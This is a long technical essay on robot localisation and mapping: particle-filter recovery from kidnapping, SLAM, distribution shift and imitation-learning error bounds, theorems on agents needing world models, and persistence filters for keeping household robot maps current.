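This lets the corridor robot recover even when all its particles are in cell 1, which the plain method could not do. Before the move, a sensor that is right 90% of the time gives an average fit of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first "no door" reading in cell 2 has a fit of only 0.1. With α_fast at 0.5 and α_slow at 0.01 (values chosen for illustration), w_fast falls to 0.46 and w_slow to 0.813, so about 43% of the new particles are random. After the second "no door" reading, cell 1 has about 25% of the total weight and cells 2 and 4 have about 36% each, so cell 1 is no longer the most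 likely position.

The method also adds random particles needlessly when people or furniture block the sensors. A robot facing the curtain in cell 1 gets exactly the same readings, so the method again places 43% of its particles at random. About a quarter of those land back in cell 1, which leaves roughly a third of all the particles away from the correct pose. Averaging over several readings protects against a brief glitch but not a lasting obstruction, and it delays the response to a real move. In one of the textbook's examples, a referee moved a soccer robot. The first marker the robot detected afterwards triggered no random particles, and the robot needed several more detections to find its place.

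If the obstruction lasts long enough, w_slow gradually falls to the level of w_fast and the filter stops adding random particles. Because the formula responds to a recent drop in fit, the filter can also stop adding them when the robot has been lost for a long time.

*Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2001) offers an alternative called Mixture-MCL. It generates a small share of the particles from the latest sensor reading and weights them by how well they agree with the earlier belief, which reverses the usual order. These particles start in places that match the current reading, so fewer are wasted. On data from crowded public places, Mixture-MCL did better than other leading methods. However, it is harder to program, because the software has to find poses that fit a given reading.

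### Tests of recovery

*Probabilistic Robotics* describes the random-particle remedy as a simple heuristic, and recent tests suggest that it helps. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested it on a simulated drone that was moved instantly to a different place in a two-room office. A filter with the remedy recovered in 2.9 seconds, while plain Monte Carlo localisation took 16.9 seconds. The plain filter eventually recovered perhaps because random errors in its particles' movements carried some of them to the right place, which is more likely in two rooms than in a large building.

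Physical robots have had more trouble. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) compares its own method with a widely used software package for Monte Carlo localisation, using an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot, fitted with a LiDAR on top. The researchers picked the robot up and put it down at ten places at each of three sites. The maps were between a few days and a month old, the researchers moved some furniture where they could, and people stood nearby.

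| Site | Area | Monte Carlo package | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | about 20 m² | 7 of 10, in 59 seconds on average | 10 of 10, in under a second |
| Apartment | about 70 m² | 2 of 10, in 57 seconds on average | 10 of 10, in 12 seconds on average |
| Office floor | about 600 m² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, in 16 seconds on average |

The package had an easier task than a truly kidnapped robot, because the researchers set it to search the whole map as soon as they put the robot down, so it didn't have to detect the move. It still failed in most of the apartment placements, and an apartment is where a household robot would work. Ten placements per site is a small test, the researchers designed the winning method themselves, and different settings might have helped the package, such as more particles on the large floor. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the kidnapped robot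 problem as solved just because a textbook has a formula for it.

At every update, the method of Bilevich and colleagues uses 16 distance readings to work out from scratch which poses on the map could have produced them, so an earlier mistake can't rule out the correct pose. The method also allows for some readings that disagree with the map. It requires 80% of them to match if the pose is within about a metre of a wall and 70% elsewhere, thresholds based on a month of LiDAR recordings in the laboratory. The researchers prove that the correct pose will be among the candidates if enough readings match, but they acknowledge that the robot may lose its place for a while if too many people or objects get in the way. The proof therefore covers a changing room only if the changes stay roughly within what the designers expected.

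*Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also searches the whole map afresh. It uses a single LiDAR scan from a stationary robot and saves time by considering only positions the robot could reach.

### Building the map at the same time

All these methods need a finished map. A robot in a new home has none, and it can't draw one as it drives and then use it, because it needs a map to work out its pose, and errors in the pose would distort the map. SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, estimates the pose and the map together. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Canh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Smith and Cheeseman in the 1980s.

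Estimating position is hardest when the robot returns to a familiar place by a new route. Suppose a vacuum drives from the hallway through three rooms and back, but its accumulated errors put it two metres from the hallway on the map. If the software recognises the hallway, it can measure the error and spread the correction back along the whole route, which also corrects the map of the rooms in between. This step, called loop closure, goes wrong if the software mistakes one place for another that looks similar, because it then distorts the map to join two separate places.

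SLAM makes a map without human help, but it still assumes the world is static. Canh and colleagues note that SLAM based on shapes alone works best when the environment doesn't change. If a robot comes back and finds an armchair two metres from its mapped position, either the robot's pose estimate is wrong or somebody has moved the chair. As with the curtain, measurements of the chair alone fit both explanations. The robot can use walls and other fixed objects to work out which is right, if it can sense enough of them.

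### What the theory leaves out

The Bayes filter estimates where a robot is on a map, but not the probability that the map is still right. In Gammelli and colleagues' version, the map is explicitly "treated as known and fixed". Suppose a vacuum drives to the stored position of its dock and detects nothing there. The filter can attribute this to a sensor error or a wrong pose, but not to someone having moved the dock, because the belief doesn't include that possibility. Its probability is effectively zero, and as in the corridor, no amount of evidence can raise it.

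Designers can add the missing possibilities by estimating the positions of objects along with the robot's pose. However, Fox and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects. In the four-cell corridor, adding ten objects that could each be in any cell would increase the number of possibilities from four to more than four million. Tracking separately the probability that each object has moved requires less computation.

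The filter also doesn't choose what the robot does next. Thrun and colleagues give an example in which a robot calculates a 98.3% probability that a door is open. Whether it should drive through depends on how bad a crash would be, and they note that a 98.3% chance of not crashing would be unacceptable for an autopilot.

A robot can also choose moves that improve its belief about where it is. After three readings in the corridor, cells 2 and 4 were equally likely. If the robot moves one cell towards the cell 4 end, it reaches the door at cell 3 if it started in cell 2, and hits the end wall if it started in cell 4. Assuming the robot moves without error, a "door" reading then raises the probability of the correct cell to about 89%. Moving the other way would take it to a door in either case and leave the two possibilities almost equally likely. In active localisation, the robot chooses moves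 that reduce its uncertainty, but these moves may conflict with its job.

A household robot needs a policy for such cases. If two vacuums have the same filter and identical beliefs, and both find their dock missing, one may search the room while the other stops and alerts its owner, because they were programmed or trained to respond differently.

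## Why learned behaviour fails outside its training conditions

Suppose a company trains a robot vacuum to find its dock instead of programming it. People steer the robot home in a few hundred apartments, and a neural network learns to copy their steering based on the camera images. The network has no stored dock position that could go out of date, but it can still fail when an owner rearranges the room, because it learned only from those apartments as they were arranged at the time.

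### Changed inputs and changed answers

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a pair (D, f), where D is the probability distribution of the inputs and f gives the right answer for each input. The training data come from a source domain (D_S, f_S), and the system later works in a target domain (D_T, f_T). Distribution shift means that the two domains differ.

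New wallpaper changes D, the distribution of a robot's sensor readings, but not f, the function that maps each reading to the right action. The robot gets images it never got in training, but the correct turn at each spot is the same as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Moving the dock from the left end of a hallway to the right end can change f while barely changing D. From the middle of the hallway, with both ends out of view, the camera image is the same as before the move, but the robot now has to turn right instead of left to reach the dock.

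Software can detect the new wallpaper by comparing new hallway images with old ones, but no such comparison will reveal that the dock has moved. The robot needs other evidence for that, such as arriving at the left end of the hallway and finding no dock.

The usual guarantees of machine learning don't cover either change. Under these guarantees, a system's error in use will be close to its error in training if the data for both come from the same distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality behind them doesn't hold across domains.

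### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues proved a replacement for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to turn left or right. If ε(h) is the probability that a rule h gives the wrong answer, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

(The full version has another term, which allows for estimating d from a limited number of samples.)

The term ε_S(h) is the error in the source domain, which training reduces directly.

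The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the source and target domains, counting only differences that could matter to the rules the system is able to learn. Any two of those rules disagree on some fraction of inputs in each domain, and d is twice the largest gap between the two fractions for any pair of rules. Engineers can approximate a divergence of this kind without labelling images with the right action, by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the smaller the estimated divergence.

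The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule could achieve. If λ is large, no rule works well in both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce one that works in the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the target domain, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in the source domain, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_T(h*) + ½d + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), and the two errors of h* sum to λ.

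Suppose the vacuum's network makes the wrong turn for 2% of images in the training homes. If ½d is 5% and λ is 1% for the home with new wallpaper, the network makes the wrong turn for at most 8% of images there. For the moved dock, suppose the images are the same but the correct turn has reversed for 30% of them, so d is zero. Any rule must get each of those reversed images wrong either before or after the move, so λ is 30% (assuming the network could have learned the old answers perfectly), and the limit rises to 32%. The actual error is at least 28%, because the network still gives the old answer for all but 2% of images.

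The moved dock is therefore the more dangerous change, and the one that unlabelled images can't reveal. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that even removing all divergence between the inputs may not be enough. A high limit, however, means only that good performance isn't guaranteed. A robot may still do well in a home that looks nothing like the ones in its training data.

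It helps to train on a few correct examples from the new home as well. Ben-David and colleagues consider training that gives weight α to errors on these target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples. This weighted error can differ from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which shrinks as α grows. But a larger α also makes the result depend more on the small target sample, so the best weight is usually between 0 and 1.

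### Why copying an expert compounds errors

The bound treats each decision separately, but a moving robot's decisions are connected because each turn determines which image it sees next. A robot that learns by imitation therefore creates its own distribution shift. It trains on situations the expert reached, but after a mistake it may be in a situation the expert never reached.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a job, and let ε be the average chance per step that the learner chooses the wrong action in situations the expert reaches. In the worst case, one wrong turn takes the robot to a place that no demonstration covered, and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. If the risk is equal at every step, the expected number of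 mistakes is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, this comes to about 5. It could be worse if the risk is concentrated at the start. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps also allows for a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards, and 10% of 100 mistakes is 10. The general bound covers this case as well:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy, where each step has a cost of at most one, and J(π*) is the expert's. Because the extra cost can grow with the square of the job's length, a job ten times as long can lead to a hundred times as many extra mistakes. This is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples in which the cost does grow this fast.

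They also offered a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then does the job itself. The expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner gets into, the software adds these examples to the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection. After several rounds, the data include the situations that follow the learner's own mistakes. The guarantee becomes

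J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the part that grows with T is 0.1, compared with 10 for plain copying.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. The constant could be larger than 0.1, and ε_N may be higher than ε, because one policy now has to handle awkward situations as well as the tidy ones the expert meets. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof assumes a learning method with certain mathematical properties. Most importantly, u is small only if the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. A vacuum that turns into a corner can back out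 within a few steps, so u is small. If it drives off the top of the stairs, even an expert cannot finish the job, so u is close to T and DAgger loses its advantage over plain copying.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a kart-racing game, they trained a simple steering program on a track with no barriers, where a steering error could send the kart over the edge. Plain copying did not improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

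In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration began from that position. Learners trained on the situations they themselves reached eventually learned to get free. At its best, DAgger covered an average distance of 3,030 on levels about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

In these experiments, DAgger corrected the shift that the learner itself caused, while the racetrack stayed the same. If someone moves the dock after the last round of training, the expert's answers are out of date, and the robot again faces the problem of a large λ.

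Later theory shows that errors can grow even faster in robots. Ross and Bagnell's bound counts wrong choices, but a robot arm or wheel can be off by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple learned policies can then grow exponentially with the length of the job, even in systems that look easy to control. If an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grew by 10% per step, it would reach about 14 millimetres after 100 steps. The paper also finds that plain copying avoids exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough, and gives evidence that more sophisticated policies can reduce it. But if the system is unstable, so that small deviations grow unless something corrects them, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

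### Shortcuts

A policy can also learn the wrong rule without making any mistakes in training. Suppose the dock stood next to a floor lamp in every training home. "Drive to the dock" and "drive to the lamp" then produce the same movements in every example. Both rules have a source error of zero and would pass a test on fresh recordings from the same homes. They produce different movements only when someone moves the dock or the lamp without the other.

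In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem. They suggest it may be common to all learning systems, including animals and students. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn whichever features are easiest, such as the background or texture of a picture, so they may classify the same object differently when its surroundings change. Similarly, a tall, bright lamp is probably easier to recognise than a low black dock.

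More data of the same kind doesn't help. A million more recordings from homes with a lamp beside the dock would fit both rules as well as the first hundred did. The training set needs homes where the lamp and the dock are apart, which is one reason developers deliberately vary the conditions. To get such homes, developers must either anticipate that lamps could be a problem or collect recordings from homes so varied that such coincidences don't hold across the data.

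### What a robust agent must have learned

The lamp rule fails because moving the lamp doesn't move the dock. An agent would seem to need a model of cause and effect to avoid every failure of this kind. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a formal version of this idea.

A causal model describes the environment as a set of variables, such as where the lamp is and where the dock is, with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable from outside, for example by fixing the lamp in one room or moving it by a set distance. The agent receives some of the variables as inputs, makes a decision and gets a score. Its regret δ is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

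The theorem makes strong assumptions. The decision must not affect any environment variable that influences the score. The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise one fixed policy would work everywhere. The agent must also have low regret under every local intervention on the environment variables and every random mixture of such interventions. The agent may be told which change has happened. An agent that has to detect the change itself has a harder task, so it needs everything that an agent told about the change needs.

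Under these assumptions, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score from the choices of an agent with zero regret. This holds for almost all environments, except in finely balanced cases, which have probability zero. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret.

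The proof reconstructs the agent's model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot must search either the hall or the kitchen for its dock, and it scores one point for choosing the right room. An experimenter wants to find p, the robot's implied probability that the dock is in the hall when someone has put the lamp there. The experimenter tells the robot that, with probability q, someone will put the lamp in the hall and leave the dock alone, and that otherwise someone will put the dock in the kitchen. The robot knows q but not which of the two changes was made.

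The dock is in the hall with probability qp, so an optimal robot searches the kitchen when qp is below one half and the hall when it is above. If the robot switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the lamp in the kitchen. If the probability that the dock is in the hall is still 0.8, the lamp has no effect on the dock. If it drops to 0.1, the lamp does have an effect, and the experimenter can draw an arrow from the lamp to the dock. The experimenter can use further mixtures to find the causes of those causes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly explains that controlling the score requires knowing the structure of its direct causes, then of their causes, and so on.

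A good sensor can replace a causal model for as long as the sensor works. Roombas that follow infrared beams can find a dock that someone has moved, though they have no model of how docks come to move. This is not a counterexample to Richens and Everitt's result, because they also count the loss of an input as a change that the agent must withstand. If a sofa blocks the beam, the Roomba cannot tell where the dock is, whereas a robot with a causal model could still search the likelier room.

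Taken literally, the assumptions exclude most of robotics. A robot's movements change its own position, which affects whether it succeeds, so navigation violates the condition on decisions. Richens and Everitt adopted this condition mainly for simplicity and expect that the theorem can be proved without it. The requirement that an agent be robust to every local intervention is a more serious problem, because no robot meets it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. This seems right, but the theorem doesn't specify which parts would be missing.

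### Many tasks in one environment

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without any internal representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this could work for an agent that pursues many different goals. The agent's actions affect its environment, but the way the environment responds to them doesn't change.

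A world model here means the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other, and the probabilities stay constant over time. Goals are sequences of steps, or a choice between sequences. One of the examples is a robot cleaner that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station, which is a goal of depth three. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability of success. The theorem states that its policy then determines each P to within

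√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If docking from a given spot works 80% of the time, δ is 0.1, and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.06. This limit shrinks as the goals get longer or the agent gets better.

The proof again uses a point at which the agent switches. Before a series of ten docking attempts, the agent must commit to succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. If its true success rate is 80%, "more than seven" is the better choice, with a 68% chance. "More than eight" has only a 38% chance, so an optimal agent switches to "at most eight". Anyone who observes the switch can infer a success rate between about 74% and 84% without watching any docking attempts. Longer series narrow the range.

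Brooks's view that a robot can act without a model of the world still holds for agents that optimize only for the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still reveal nothing about how likely its actions are to lead to each outcome. A robot that steers left or right to stay in a beam is close to this case. An agent does need a model to achieve long sequences of goals.

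They also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition, but the procedure still recovered an accurate model on average. Agents with uneven abilities may therefore contain world models too, though a real environment such as a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

The formula allows an agent to ignore some rare events. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone moves the dock while the robot is cleaning. With the same δ and n as before, the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy every condition and still treat the dock as fixed. It would achieve its goals nearly as often as the best possible agent because the dock rarely moves.

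Richens and colleagues also conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks. Suppose the lamp and the dock are always in the same room, and the owner picks a new room each morning. A robot that has learned this pattern can plan for any goal in that home without knowing whether the owner puts the dock by the lamp or the lamp by the dock, because both explanations predict the same arrangement. If the owner then moves the lamp for some other reason, the two explanations predict different locations for the dock. Doing a hundred chores in one apartment therefore doesn't show that a robot could do them in another.

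### Objections and later results

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem to support the idea that every good regulator must contain a model of the system it controls. According to both of the newer papers, the theorem proves much less, because a regulator that always takes the same action could satisfy it.

Two papers from 2026 address some of the limits of the 2025 theorem, which assumed that the agent could observe everything and never chose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents with limited sensors and, if δ is below one half, to agents that make randomised choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

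In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires low regret on average instead of competence at every goal, which is closer to how engineers measure robots. Nayebi also considers tests that depend only on what the agent can observe. Different hidden worlds can then produce identical observations, so good performance no longer guarantees a recoverable model of the world behind the sensors. Good performance does still require a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures. This memory resembles the belief in a Bayes filter, but Nayebi derives it from good performance, whereas a filter's designers build it in.

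Nayebi adds that all these results are limited, because no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test. If the dock stays put in every test home, we can't infer from a perfect score how the robot represents a dock that moves.

Developers have started to use the theorems as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a model that simulates environments for language-based agents, cites the 2025 result as establishing that general-purpose agents need them. Richens and colleagues argue that the result removes a key motivation for methods that avoid explicit models. This goes further than the proof, which implies that a sufficiently general agent trained without a separate model also contains a world model, and doesn't establish which method is quicker. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*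 (2026), people now apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the effects of actions. A network that produces convincing video of a living room may still have the wrong probabilities for what happens when a robot pushes a chair.

For general autonomy, the theorems are most useful as a test of training data. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't be robust, if its data fit several causal models equally well. A company that claims its robot will cope with any home should therefore be able to explain how its data separate docks from lamps, and every other pair of things that usually go together. Probably no data set collected in advance can do this for all homes. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about environments too complex to model beforehand. An agent there has to do some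 of its learning while it operates, and it can learn only as fast as it can act and observe the results.

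## Experiments on keeping a robot's map up to date

A robot that uses a Bayes filter with a fixed map can't infer that someone has moved the dock. One remedy is to store the probability that each object on the map is still where the robot last detected it. Most homes are what roboticists call semi-static, meaning that most things in them stay put during a visit but may have moved by the next one.

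### The persistence filter

Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, introduced a method of computing this probability called the persistence filter. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, in this case the object's disappearance from its place. The designer chooses a survival function S(t), the probability that an object is still in place a time t after the robot first detected it. The designer also needs two error rates for the robot's detector: P_M, the chance of missing an object that is there, and P_F, the chance of reporting one that isn't.

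The probability that the object is still there, given everything the detector has reported, is

p(there at time t | reports) = S(t) · p(reports | there) / p(reports)

The fraction changes only when the robot checks for the object. Between checks, S(t) keeps falling and the belief falls with it, so an object last checked five days ago gets a lower probability than one checked five minutes ago.

If the risk of disappearing is the same every day, the formula reduces to two short steps. Let b be the belief after the last look, Δ the number of days since then, and λ the daily risk. The belief first decays:

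b⁻ = b · e^(−λΔ)

If the robot then looks and finds nothing, the new belief is

b = b⁻ · P_M / (b⁻ · P_M + (1 − b⁻) · (1 − P_F))

If it does detect the object, 1 − P_M replaces P_M, and P_F replaces 1 − P_F. The object's expected stay is 1/λ.

### A moved dock

Suppose a dock stays in one place for about 1,000 days on average, so on any given day there is a 99.9% chance that it isn't moved. The robot looks for it once a day, with a 20% chance of missing a dock that is there and a 0.1% chance of reporting one that isn't. The robot starts out certain of the dock's position, and then the owner moves the dock.

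Before the first look, the robot's belief that the dock is still there is 0.999. After the look fails, the possibility that the robot overlooked the dock has a weight of 0.999 × 0.2 = 0.1998, and the possibility that the dock has gone has a weight of 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The new belief is 0.1998 / (0.1998 + 0.000999), or 0.995. The table continues the calculation and compares the dock with an object that stays for two days on average, such as a mug.

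| Failed looks, one a day | Belief that the dock is still there | Belief that the mug is still there |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.995 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.971 | 0.03 |
| Three | 0.866 | 0.004 |
| Four | 0.562 | under 0.001 |
| Five | 0.204 | under 0.001 |

Rosen and colleagues suggest deleting an object when the belief drops below a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the robot deletes the mug after one failed look and the dock after five. Until then, the dock's old position remains its most likely location, so the robot keeps driving back there.

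This persistence is usually right. If the robot deleted the dock from its map after a single failed look, it would wrongly delete a dock that hadn't moved about 200 times in 1,000 days. Waiting for five failures in a row reduces this to about once in ten years. On the rare day when the dock really has moved, the robot's strong prior that it is still there leads to a few wasted trips, which make the robot look stupid. Even one wasted trip could strand a robot vacuum with a nearly empty battery.

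A better detector shortens the delay. If the robot overlooked the dock only 2% of the time, two failed looks would bring the belief down to 0.28. Looking more often also helps. Five failed looks on the same day bring the belief down to 0.24, almost as low as five spread over five days. However, the calculation, like the Bayes filter, treats each look as independent evidence. If a sofa blocks the view, all five looks fail for the same reason, and the robot deletes from its map a dock that is still there.

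The robot can use the filter only to judge whether the dock has left its old place. After deleting the dock from its map, the robot still needs a way to search for it and a way to recognise it as the same dock somewhere else.

### Choosing how fast beliefs decay

The result depends heavily on the survival function, which the designer has to choose in advance. Rosen and colleagues suggest learning a typical rate for each class of object, such as chairs or coffee cups. The daily risk can also vary. In an office that closes overnight, it could drop to zero every evening. It could also start high and then fall, so that anything still in place after a while is probably part of the building. When the designer knows very little, Rosen and colleagues derive a general-purpose function that averages over rates from very fast to very slow.

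The researchers tested the filter on simulated reports about a single object. In the main tests, each run lasted 1,000 units of time, and the object vanished at a random moment. The robot visited every 50 units on average and looked about five times each visit. The researchers compared a filter using the true survival function, one using the general-purpose function, and a simple rule that relies only on the latest look. They varied both of the detector's error rates from 1% to 40% and ran 100 sequences for each setting.

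The filter with the true survival function tracked the object's real state most closely throughout. The general-purpose version tracked it better than the simple rule in most settings, but worse when the detector was very accurate or visits were rare. Both filters were clearly better than the rule at deciding what to delete. These results show that the mathematics works when the world behaves as the model assumes, but they provide no evidence about a real room, where several objects may move at once and the robot may mistake one for another.

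In *Perpetua*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues (2025) criticise the filter for tracking only one pattern of disappearance per object, needing the survival function in advance, and assuming that anything that vanishes is permanently gone. The last assumption can make a robot slow to recognise that an object has returned. For example, if the owner puts the moved dock back after the robot has failed to find it for 20 days, and the software has kept the old entry, the robot has to detect the dock on four days in a row before its belief that the dock is there rises above one half, because the model treats the first three detections as false alarms.

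*Perpetua* adds a second filter that estimates when a missing object will reappear, and software that switches between the two filters. It also learns several patterns from past observations, such as hourly and daily changes, and uses the one that best fits recent reports. On simulated and real data, its estimates were more accurate than those of comparable methods. This approach suits an office door that opens on weekdays and closes at weekends, but not a dock that moves once in three years, because there is hardly any pattern to learn.

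### Learning which objects move

*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) presents HiPer, a version of the persistence filter that estimates a separate rate for each object. When the robot finds a new object, the software looks up the 30 objects in its training data that are most similar in appearance and size, and bases the starting rate on how long those stayed in place. *PreSIST* (2026) describes an alternative that gets the starting estimate from a vision-language model.

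HiPer then adjusts the estimate as the robot observes the object. It stores two numbers, a and b, which are roughly the number of days the object stayed in place and the number of times it moved. The expected chance that the object stays another day is a/(a + b). For the dock, the researchers' settings would give a = 31.97 and b = 0.03, or a 99.9% chance. If the robot recognises the dock in a new place, b rises by about one and the daily chance drops to 96.9%, which corresponds to moving about once a month. If the owner soon moves the dock again, the robot's belief that it is still in place falls to 0.86 after the robot fails to find it once, and to about 0.50 after a second failure.

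These numbers stay with the object when it moves, whereas a filter tied to a location would start again from the original rate. If two mugs look alike but one never leaves its shelf, HiPer gradually gives them different forecasts, while a filter with one fixed rate keeps treating them the same.

The main test used 120 simulated sequences in homes kept out of training. Each sequence had eight visits, between half a day and seven days apart. In total, the sequences included 3,560 moves and 1,357 removals. A second test used repeated scans of 47 real indoor environments. After each visit, every method had to give the probability that each object would still be in place at the next visit.

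The researchers scored these forecasts by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the method gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and a method that always answers 50% scores 0.69. They also measured premature deletions, where a method removes an object that is still there, and stale entries, where it keeps an object that has gone.

| Method | Forecast error, simulation | Premature deletions, simulation | Stale entries, simulation | Forecast error, real scans |
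|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that never forgets | 2.470 | Deletes nothing | 100% | 1.754 |
| Fuse-then-decay | 0.879 | 14.6% | 83.8% | 0.551 |
| POCD | 0.402 | Deletes nothing | 100% | 0.375 |
| ELite | 0.365 | 11.8% | 1.1% | 0.382 |
| Persistence filter with one rate | 0.341 | 8.9% | 0.8% | 0.377 |
| HiPer | 0.265 | 10.2% | 1.3% | 0.310 |

(POCD and ELite are earlier methods for updating maps, and fuse-then-decay combines ELite's updates with a decay over time.)

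HiPer gave the best forecasts in both tests, and in simulation it beat the single-rate persistence filter in 116 of the 120 sequences. But its better forecasts didn't lead to better deletions, as the single-rate filter made slightly fewer premature deletions and left slightly fewer stale entries. The real scans are too limited to show which filter deletes better, because only 23 objects left their places across all 47 environments, and none of the differences in deletion was statistically significant.

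Most of the improvement came from giving each object its own starting rate. When the researchers gave every object the same starting rate, the error in simulation rose from 0.265 to 0.326. When they kept the individual starting rates but switched off later learning, it rose only to 0.274. On the real scans, later learning made no measurable difference. This isn't strong evidence against later learning, because the robot made 44% of those forecasts before it had any history of the object.

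The researchers used common sense to write a table of lifetimes by hand, with one day for bread, one to three days for a mug and ten years for a sink. In simulation, the table's error was 0.545, worse than using one tuned rate for everything. This was partly because the software often misidentified objects, but even with the correct labels the error was 0.390. The table ranked the objects well but got their actual lifetimes wrong. However, the simulator didn't set its rates by type of object, so a table might do better in a real home.

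The researchers also gave the filter the true simulated rate of every object. Its forecasts were no better than HiPer's, because which object moves next is largely a matter of chance.

HiPer showed a more serious weakness on a smaller data set of 26 robot visits to five rooms, where people rearranged things between nearly every pair of visits. It had learned in simulation that objects stay for weeks, and its error here was 1.528, far worse than always answering 50%. After the researchers retuned each method on the other four rooms, HiPer's error fell to 0.498, but the single-rate filter still did better at 0.427. Five rooms are too few to establish which method is better, but the results show that a model of change can itself suffer from distribution shift. HiPer copes with moved objects, but its starting estimates assume that objects in the new place move about as often as those in its training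 data.

### Maps that follow the light

When the light has changed, a robot's failure to see a landmark is weak evidence that the landmark is gone. After dark, a camera may miss most landmarks even though nothing has moved. Outdoor robots that repeat a route face this problem every day, and one long experiment compared ways of updating their maps.

Researchers taught a small tracked robot a short closed path through a forest park in Kralupy nad Vltavou, Czechia, and had it repeat the path over three months. The robot steered by comparing its camera image with 32 local maps along the way and correcting for the sideways shift between them. Each map consisted of visual features, which are small distinctive patches of an image. The researchers drove the robot with three kinds of map in almost 200 sessions:

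- A fixed map worked until the light changed a lot, as from day to night, and then navigation failed.
- A map rebuilt from the latest run kept up with the light but drifted slightly, which usually became noticeable after several runs.
- A map that scored each feature by how well it had matched in the past, and replaced the worst ones, guided the robot through sessions that began in the late afternoon and ended at night.

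They then replayed 5,696 recorded images through the navigation software and compared its steering corrections with ones people had marked by hand. This comparison included a fourth strategy, which looks for regular cycles in each feature's visibility and picks the features most likely to be visible at the current hour. This strategy was the most accurate, followed by the scored map. The map from the latest run was unexpectedly inaccurate, which the researchers attributed to blurred images and cheap hardware, among other causes.

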